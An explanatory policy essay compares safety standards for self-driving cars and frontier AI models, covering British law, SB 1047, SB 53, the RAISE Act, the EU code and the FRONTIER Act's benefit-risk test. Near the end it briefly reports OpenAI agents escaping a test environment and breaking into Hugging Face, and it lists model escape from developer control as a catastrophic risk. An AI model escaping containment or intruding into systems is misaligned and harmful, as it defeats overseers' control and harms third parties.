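Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress for a different requirement, mandatory safety management systems, in a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026). Such a system is a company's process for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. It can be evidence that a company takes safety seriously, but not that a particular vehicle drives well. Duffy also asked for driverless-vehicle standards and an end to restrictive limits on deployment.

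### Britain's careful and competent driver

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles.

The phrase resembles the British legal test for careless driving, which compares a driver's conduct with that of a competent and careful driver. Courts have long applied this test to human drivers. It is more demanding than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding.

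Unlike American manufacturers, British developers will need permission before deployment. The government may authorize a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it, and must consider the principles when judging this. A company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Officials must keep checking the performance of authorized vehicles against the principles, and may suspend or withdraw an authorization.

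The Act does not define the benchmark in numbers. In June 2025 the Department for Transport asked the public and industry for evidence on how to interpret the benchmark and assess vehicles against it. The government said at the time that it planned to bring the whole system into operation in the second half of 2027.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, shows one way to make the benchmark measurable. Its guidance models a careful driver responding to a car that cuts in from the next lane. The modeled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. If this driver could avoid the crash, the automated system should avoid it too.

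For a car that cuts in while traveling 25 mph slower, the model gives a threshold of about 80 feet. If the gap is 100 feet, the careful driver in the model would stop in time, so a collision counts against the system. If the gap is 60 feet, that driver would also crash, so the system only has to limit the harm.

This calculation is precise and repeatable, but it covers only cars cutting in. A regulator would need other models for a child near an ice cream truck, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a flooded road. In many such situations, careful drivers differ in what they would do.

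### Fixed scenarios or a general benchmark

Another way to apply a general benchmark is to count crashes. Americans suffer about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below that, a fleet with no deaths would have to drive

−ln(0.05) / (1.2 × 10^-8) ≈ 250 million miles.

If careful drivers have half the average death rate, the required distance doubles. A single death lengthens it further. Injuries are more common, so a fleet's injury rate can be measured much sooner, but a fleet with few minor crashes might still have unusually many fatal ones. A major software update in effect changes the driver, so it is unclear how much the earlier miles still prove.

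Fixed scenarios avoid this problem. After an update, a tester can move the same dummy pedestrian in front of the same car and see whether the car touches it. The manufacturer knows what it must achieve, and NHTSA can take enforcement action over a failed test without proving that anyone would have been hurt. But developers can train and adjust their software for the published tests. A robotaxi could pass an official construction-zone test that uses cones and still misread a worker's hand signals.

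American law limits NHTSA's power to set qualitative standards. If it wrote "drive as safely as a careful and competent human" into a vehicle standard without specifying a test, manufacturers could argue that compliance depended on opinion rather than measurement. A court following *Chrysler* would probably agree. Congress would have to create a separate duty to meet such a benchmark, as the SELF DRIVE Act would do for safety cases.

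NHTSA can already use its recall power against a robotaxi that passes school buses or speeds through construction zones, but it has to find the defect after the vehicles are on public roads. Under the British system, someone outside the company must judge the vehicle's driving before deployment, and track tests cannot fully measure whether it meets the standard.

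## California's "reasonable assurance" bill and the state AI laws that followed

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, an AI bill by Senator Scott Wiener. Its original safety standard was "reasonable assurance", the phrase that describes how sure the NRC must be before a reactor may run. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The legislature removed the phrase "reasonable assurance" before passing the bill in August.

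### Four versions of the duty

| Version | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Decide whether it "can reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model has a hazardous capability |
| June 5 | Decide whether it can give "reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability and will not come close to one |
| June 18 | Adopt a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that it will not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
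| August, as passed | Take "reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses such a risk |

The earliest test, set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, concerned what a model could do. A "hazardous capability" was an ability to help someone cause one of the listed harms in a way that would be much harder without the model. The bill excused a developer from most of the other duties if it could exclude the possibility that its model had such a capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for later changes to the model.

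The June 5 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) changed the standard to "reasonable assurance" and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer that could not give this assurance about a model's capabilities could still train the model under a written safety protocol, provided the protocol gave reasonable assurance either that the model would not prove hazardous or that safeguards would prevent an unreasonable risk.

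Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed dropping the exemption and requiring a protocol for every covered model. The test now concerned risk rather than capability, so a model capable of giving instructions for making a dangerous virus could pass if its safeguards reliably kept users from getting them.

Nuclear law requires the regulator to have reasonable assurance, but SB 1047 would have left that judgment to the developer, with a senior officer certifying compliance under penalty of perjury. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the certifications. No version of the bill required a state license. The committee's version came closest to requiring outside approval, because from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model.

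### Whether anyone could give the assurance

Developers and investors objected that nobody could know enough about a model to make such a promise. In a May letter about the earlier wording, the software industry association SIIA and other trade groups called the required certainty "impracticable if not impossible to obtain" (SIIA, 2024). They also asked how close to a hazardous capability was too close, and what made a margin of safety reasonable.

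The bill's supporters replied that it did not demand certainty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agrees with critics that nobody could guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model, but points out that the June text expressly required less. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener told the two investment firms that a wrong prediction made in good faith was not perjury. He added that the large AI companies had already publicly committed to the safety testing the bill required.

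That answers the claim that the bill required proof of safety, but not a narrower complaint from one of the firms. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) noted that the bill said only that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, and that otherwise "there is no guidance provided" on its meaning. The NRC's phrase is just as vague on paper, but detailed regulations specify what it requires. California would have had to develop equivalent regulations from nothing, through a division that did not yet exist.

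The science of testing models was also immature. Brookings accepts that discovering everything a large language model can do is difficult, and that the industry was still working out how to do it. It also cites evidence that a determined user could strip the safeguards from a leading openly released model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The developer of such a model could hardly base its assurance on those safeguards.

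The trade groups took this difficulty as a reason to reject the standard, but it could equally be a reason not to release the model. The NRC would refuse a license to a reactor owner who said that nobody knew how to show the design was safe. The objection is decisive only if one assumes that developers should be free to release models whose dangers nobody can yet assess.

### From assurance to care

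Wiener amended the bill in August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He partly conceded the developers' point, writing that models can behave unexpectedly and that "not all potential harms could be foreseen". He wrote that reasonable care was the most common standard in existing tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Reasonable care means the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

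Reasonable assurance depends on the evidence about the model, whereas reasonable care depends on the developer's conduct. Suppose a company runs every test that experts recommend and finds nothing alarming, but the experts agree that the tests would miss about half of all dangerous abilities. The company has probably taken reasonable care in its testing, because nobody could have tested better, but it does not have reasonable assurance that the model is safe. The standards differ most when testing methods are poor, as they were in 2024.

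The change also affected what the state would have had to prove. No version required the developer to persuade an official before release, so the attorney general would have had to sue and prove a violation. Under the June wording, showing that the developer's protocol and tests left too much doubt could have been enough. Under the August wording, the attorney general would have had to show that a reasonable developer would have done more.

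The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists four considerations for judging care, all "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

Comparing a company with other developers gives a court something concrete to use, but it is a weak test if the whole industry is careless. Since no consideration was conclusive, a court could still have found that a company fell short even if it did what its competitors did.

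The August amendments also weakened enforcement by limiting civil penalties to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The June text had no such limit, although Wiener said in July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure. The bill set the maximum civil penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation.

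The passed text barred the attorney general from seeking penalties before harm was imminent, but not from seeking injunctions, the court orders that could stop a release. Brookings describes the bar more broadly, as covering any suit before that point. Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury, so the practical difference may have been small. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, and gave some of the division's work to an existing state agency.

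Brookings expected the new wording to bring "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". That fairly describes the duty of care, but the final bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Because this clause did not mention care, a company that tested carefully and learned that its model was dangerous could still have been forbidden to release it. The bill therefore required a level of safety, although the legislature had dropped "reasonable assurance", the NRC's term for confidence.

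### The veto

The amendments won over some critics but not others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill would deter harm by clarifying the standard of care, as reported in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). He also valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety protocols. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) argues that no amendment could fix the bill's basic fault, that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". The choice between "reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care" was secondary for these opponents because they did not want developers to be responsible for what users did.

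Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, for reasons that had little to do with either phrase. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of where the system was used.

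The veto therefore does not show that a governor would reject a reasonable-assurance standard, or even a reasonable-care one. A year later, despite his concern about small models, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and places its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature revived the prohibition in June 2025, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that version required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The state could therefore have acted against a company with inadequate precautions, even if the company had followed its own policy.

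Governor Kathy Hochul proposed "a complete rewrite" of the bill (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). Legislators at first refused, then won some concessions. Hochul signed the original text in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amended act "closely tracks" California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must still write a safety framework, publish it and adhere to it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. They must also report safety incidents. New York kept some features of its own:

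- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, as noted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad, but it is the state's attorney general who sues for civil penalties.
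- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.
- Large developers must keep up-to-date filings on their ownership and business with the state.

The ban on releasing a model at an unreasonable risk appears not to have survived in the final RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, lists the ownership filings as the most notable state requirement missing from the draft. If the final act still banned such releases, that would have been a far more important omission. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise describes the final act as requiring developers to disclose basic precautions.

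The new office's rules could make the act more demanding. But an agency can only add detail to duties that the statute creates, and a duty to publish and follow a framework probably does not let the office decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Complying while doing little

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and govern themselves. The law generally counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, notify the state of serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

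Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that these duties have no minimum content. In its view, SB 53 would let a large company declare that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company that later finds a promise inconvenient can publish a new policy that omits it. The group also points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use.

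Taken literally, the claim is slightly overstated. A one-line framework would probably be unlawful, because the document has to address each required subject. But suppose a company's framework promises one test for biological risks before each release, after which its chief executive will decide whether to proceed. The test shows that the model gives amateurs substantial help with a weapon, but the chief executive releases it anyway, and the company publishes an accurate summary of the result. The company has done what it promised and disclosed what it found, so it is hard to see which duty it has broken. Under the final text of SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the release itself was illegal.

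SB 53 can discourage ambitious promises because it makes a company's commitments enforceable, so a detailed framework gives the state more to enforce than a vague one. Legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators also exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

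Having to publish a framework still puts some pressure on companies. Journalists, customers and rivals can read a weak one, and an injured person's lawyer could use it as evidence of carelessness. Experience with voluntary promises suggests that this pressure is limited. CSIS cites a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

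A separate weakness is that, without audits, California depends largely on whistleblowers, press reports and the attorney general's suspicions to discover that a company has broken its commitments. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before final passage. New York's legislature also dropped a similar requirement. Developers in both states must disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use them.

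Illinois kept the requirement. Its SB 315 resembles the other two laws but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, but standards can still be low if the auditor measures the company only against the company's own framework. The company in the example would pass such an audit, because it ran its single test and its chief executive made the decision.

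Wiener and Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, joined others in a letter urging AI companies to agree on a common pace of development, with independent verification, according to Wiener's office. They said the agreement would not replace government action. It would cover when companies should hold back, a decision the state laws leave to each company.

### Acceptable risk in the European code

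The European Union also lets developers define acceptable risk, but gives a public authority more power to disagree. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as catastrophes. These duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply.

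A company that signs the code divides each risk into tiers, states which tiers it will accept, and justifies its choice. It also commits not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable under those criteria. The company in the earlier example would have to state in advance what test result would stop a release, rather than leave the decision to its chief executive. The code generally calls for outside evaluation, although a company can skip this if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find qualified evaluators.

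Nobody has to approve the criteria before release. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the Commission can challenge them under the AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate the model. Under Article 93, it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern. A company that does not comply faces a fine, which it can contest before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

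The Commission can therefore in effect reject a company's criteria by finding that the company has not met its legal duty to reduce systemic risk. Companies that refuse to sign the code have the same duty and must show that they meet it in some other adequate way. The weakness is that, as with NHTSA's recalls, the regulator may have to build its case after the product is in use, and a company cannot take back model weights it has released to the public.

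The table compares SB 1047 with the laws now on the books:

| Law | Standard | Who judges compliance | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | Reasonable care, and no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court, if the attorney general sues | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework and follow it | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
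| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Publish a framework and follow it | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Publish a framework and follow it | Independent auditors, then the state | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Keep systemic risk within criteria that the developer sets and justifies | The European Commission, subject to the Court of Justice | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

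## The FRONTIER Act's test that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

No current state AI law limits how much catastrophic risk a developer may accept. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill from July 2026, contains a test of acceptable risk. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whoever applies the test must consider the probability and size of both.

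The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft ran to nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also provided for private companies to evaluate developers' risk mitigation under the supervision of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

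The July bill keeps the private evaluators but puts them under a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in share prices does not count toward the $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

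- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, only catastrophes count against a model, but the bill doesn't define "anticipated benefits" or limit which kinds count. Suppose a model helps unconnected criminals steal $10 million from each of 1,000 companies. The thefts total $10 billion, but no single incident reaches $1 billion, so a reviewer could leave them all out while counting every dollar that honest customers gain from the model.

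### Who applies the test

The bill sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
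| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo an annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safety measures are adequate |

The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training made models below 10^26 operations dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

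A large developer sets its own risk thresholds in its framework and decides whether to release a model. The bill does not require those thresholds to satisfy the benefit test, and the annual auditor checks only whether the developer has followed its framework, as in Illinois.

The benefit test applies only to very large developers. The developer chooses a licensed private company, called an independent verification organization (IVO), to apply it. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the test "the benchmark for IVO assessment". The IVO must report at least every six months on whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation meet that benchmark. Its review also covers models that the developer uses only internally.

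The Under Secretary applies the test indirectly, by licensing verifiers. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the verifier's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses will pass the test. If those models fail, the verifier loses its license, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make.

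The license is the main check on a careless verifier, because the bill makes verifiers almost immune from lawsuits. A person injured by a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

### What follows an inadequate assessment

Suppose that on March 1 a verifier reports to a very large developer and the Under Secretary that a model's risks exceed its benefits. The verifier recommends stronger safeguards. The bill then sets these deadlines:

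1. By March 15, the developer must tell the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do.
2. Within seven days of receiving that reply, by March 22 at the latest, the verifier must give its opinion on whether those actions are enough.
3. By March 31, the developer must send the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

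If the developer replies that it will do very little, the verifier can call the response inadequate. The developer must then pass that opinion on, but the bill does not require it to add the safeguards or withdraw the model. The penalties, up to $1 million a day for each violation, apply to duties such as hiring a verifier, giving it access and filing reports on time. The drafters foresaw that developers might reject recommendations, since they included an exception that lets a verifier keep its license when this happens, but they set no penalty for the developer.

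The Under Secretary might be able to fill part of this gap. The bill calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Only verifiers hold licenses, so the phrase may apply only to them, but elsewhere in the bill "corrective action" usually means a change by the developer. If the Under Secretary used this provision to order developers to make changes, a developer would probably argue in court that Congress had not clearly granted that power.

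The FRONTIER Act does not require a developer to obtain a favorable assessment before releasing a model. The developer may publish its report on a new model on the day of release, and the verifier might not examine the model until months later. A large developer must have a current registration and have paid a fee before releasing a model, but the registration covers ownership and contact details, not safety.

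A developer could still bind itself through its published framework. If the framework ruled out releasing a model above a certain level of risk, such a release would violate the developer's duty to follow the framework, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop it. The bill also lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for all frameworks, and these might include such a limit.

### The Secretary's emergency power

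The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary's finding of such a risk does not depend on the model's benefits, so the Secretary could stop a model even if its benefits far exceed its risks. The Secretary could not stop a model that fails the benefit test unless its risk is imminent. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk in a model that fails the benefit test must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours.

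The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, not the catastrophe itself, so it could cover any model that already has a material chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean the harm is close, because otherwise the word adds almost nothing. How far the Secretary's power extends depends on which reading a court adopts.

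The Secretary must usually give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it after making a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison.

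The burden of proof is thus the reverse of that in reactor licensing, so a model stays on the market if there is too little evidence to judge it.

### $50 billion against $1 trillion

An invented example shows how the benefit test might work. A developer expects $50 billion in benefits from a new model. The one catastrophe it foresees is an engineered pandemic causing $1 trillion in harm. The chance of this is 10 percent without safeguards and 1 percent with filters that refuse dangerous requests. The simplest way to consider probability and size together is to multiply them:

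| Chance of the pandemic | Expected harm | Benefit minus expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | +$40 billion | Pass |
| 5% | $50 billion | $0 | Break-even |
| 10% | $100 billion | −$50 billion | Fail |

The model passes the test only because of the filters, so the developer's mitigation is adequate if the 1 percent estimate is right. But the bill does not require this multiplication, so a reviewer could give extra weight to a disaster from which society might never recover and reject the model even at 1 percent.

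The estimate of 1 percent is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose an analyst reached it by multiplying four other estimates: a 50 percent chance that a terrorist group tries to use the model, a 20 percent chance that the group gets past the filters, a 50 percent chance that it then makes a working weapon, and a 20 percent chance that the attack causes a pandemic of this size.

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01

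If the true figures were 89, 36, 89 and 36 percent, the answer would be

0.89 × 0.36 × 0.89 × 0.36 ≈ 0.10.

Each of the first estimates is too low by a factor of less than two, but together these errors turn a clear pass into a clear failure. A verifier can test the filters directly, although not against every method that an attacker might invent. It has no comparable way to test how many groups will try or how far a pandemic would spread.

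Developers also could not soon show from experience that the chance of a release causing a catastrophe is below the break-even point of 5 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 59 comparable releases without a catastrophe, and by then the latest models would probably differ too much from the first ones for the early releases to count.

The benefit estimate is also open to dispute. Customers might already be able to get $45 billion of the $50 billion from existing models. If the reviewer counts only the additional $5 billion, the model fails the test even at a 1 percent risk. The bill refers to the "anticipated benefits" of the model without specifying what to compare the model with, so a developer could claim the full $50 billion.

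Even with perfect estimates, the test could excuse a developer from taking cheap precautions. Suppose another safeguard would cost $100 million and cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, 50 times its cost, but the developer could skip it because the model already passes. Under the NRC's backfit rule, by contrast, officials judge each added measure separately. The FRONTIER test also allows a more profitable model to be more dangerous.

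### Who gains and who is harmed

In the example, the $50 billion goes to the developer, its customers and perhaps the people they serve. The pandemic could kill people anywhere, including many who have never used the model, and unlike patients offered natalizumab, they could not decline the risk. At $10 million per death, a $1 trillion loss represents 100,000 deaths, and a 1 percent chance of that loss is 1,000 expected deaths.

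Governments sometimes accept harm to some people for the benefit of others, as NHTSA did when it weakened air bags to protect children. The FRONTIER test is harder to justify because a private company hired by the developer would make the judgment. The company's published assessment could also omit details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. People who might be harmed would then be unable to check the estimates their safety depends on.

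### Arguments for and against the bill

The best argument for the benefit test is that every powerful model carries some risk, so a standard that allowed no risk would amount to a ban. A model can also help protect against disasters, for example by speeding up vaccine development, so a test that ignored benefits could also lead to deaths. The benefit test still requires stronger safeguards as a model becomes more dangerous, unless its benefits grow just as fast.

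The sponsors put more emphasis on the bill's other features. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office, Obernolte argues that the bill concentrates oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models, and Trahan that it gives companies "a single, clear national standard". To create that standard, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says the provision is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

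Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, welcomed the idea of a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could encourage better testing methods, especially since the Under Secretary may revoke the license of a verifier whose methods become obsolete. But because developers choose among the verifiers, competition could reward the most lenient ones. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on independence and funding, the threat of losing a license, and the Under Secretary's power to order a repeat assessment.

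Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticized the draft, came to support the bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan said her office had worked with the group to address its concerns.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes instead that a regulator set minimum safety standards that may be raised but never lowered. The government would also have emergency authority to address imminent threats not covered by those standards, subject to prompt court review.

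ARI also argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no independent private market for verification exists yet, so the government must do the checking at first and hand it over gradually. The bill's timetable supports this concern. Very large developers have at least a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If no organization qualifies, the deadline never arrives and nobody has to apply the benefit test.

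*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls the FRONTIER Act "still a visibility bill at heart", though one with "a big stick attached". "Visibility" describes the benefit test well, since a failed assessment mainly produces information. That information could still matter, because a company would find it awkward to keep selling a model after its own verifier reported that the risks outweighed the benefits.

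Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted it to go further. When he and the other sponsors introduced it, he called it "not perfect" but said Congress needed a bill that could pass. In August he sought to add language on containment, after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that he also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. A duty to keep a model contained during testing could apply without anyone estimating the model's benefits.

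### Rival bills and existing federal holds

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers in October. The draft used the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and would have let the government block the launch of a model that posed such a risk, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. The company said it would revise the draft after other safety advocates also objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

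*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that Congress had by early December. The first is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not joined, although Trahan says they are still talking. The second is the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff of California. The third is a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only one with sponsors from both parties.

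| Bill | Who evaluates models | When the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private verifiers | When catastrophic risk is imminent | Overrides those on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | When it finds the model dangerous | Leaves them in force |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Before release, by refusing approval | Leaves them in force |
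| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | When release seems unacceptably dangerous | Leaves them in force |

The revised FRONTIER Act still has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. The SAFE AI Act would have the government write such standards and test models against them before release or internal use. Officials would then have to decide what makes a model "unacceptably dangerous", much as the NRC has had to decide what protection is adequate. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development.

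The SAFE AI Act's sponsors first released an outline on November 19. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself", and Maloy that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide release. This would put more of the burden of proof on the developer than the July FRONTIER Act does. The main drawback is that, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately, most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

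The federal government already holds back some releases without any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalize the Trump administration's "current approach". Congress has not enacted a test for that approval. Without stated criteria, a developer cannot know what to prove, and a judge has little to check a refusal against. The FRONTIER Act's benefit test is vague, but a developer could at least try to meet it with evidence.

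The July FRONTIER Act would restrict such holds. Federal officials, including the president, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order, and a developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But if officials never explained a hold, the developer would first have to prove that imminent catastrophic risk was the reason.

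## One frontier AI model judged by the three standards

Suppose a developer wants to release a new general-purpose model in December 2026. With its safeguards off, the model can break into a well-defended company network and help with advanced virology experiments. The developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added filters to catch those it doesn't refuse. Reactor, drug and vehicle law would each require a different kind of evidence that this model is safe enough, and researchers could supply only some of it.

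### Clean records and the rule of three

The owner of a reactor has to give the NRC reasonable assurance that severe accidents will be rare. A long record without accidents would seem to be the simplest evidence, but it proves less than one might expect. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that fits a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

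(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. By the same rule, when 1,100 patients had taken natalizumab for a year without a case of PML, the risk could still have been as high as 2.7 per 1,000.

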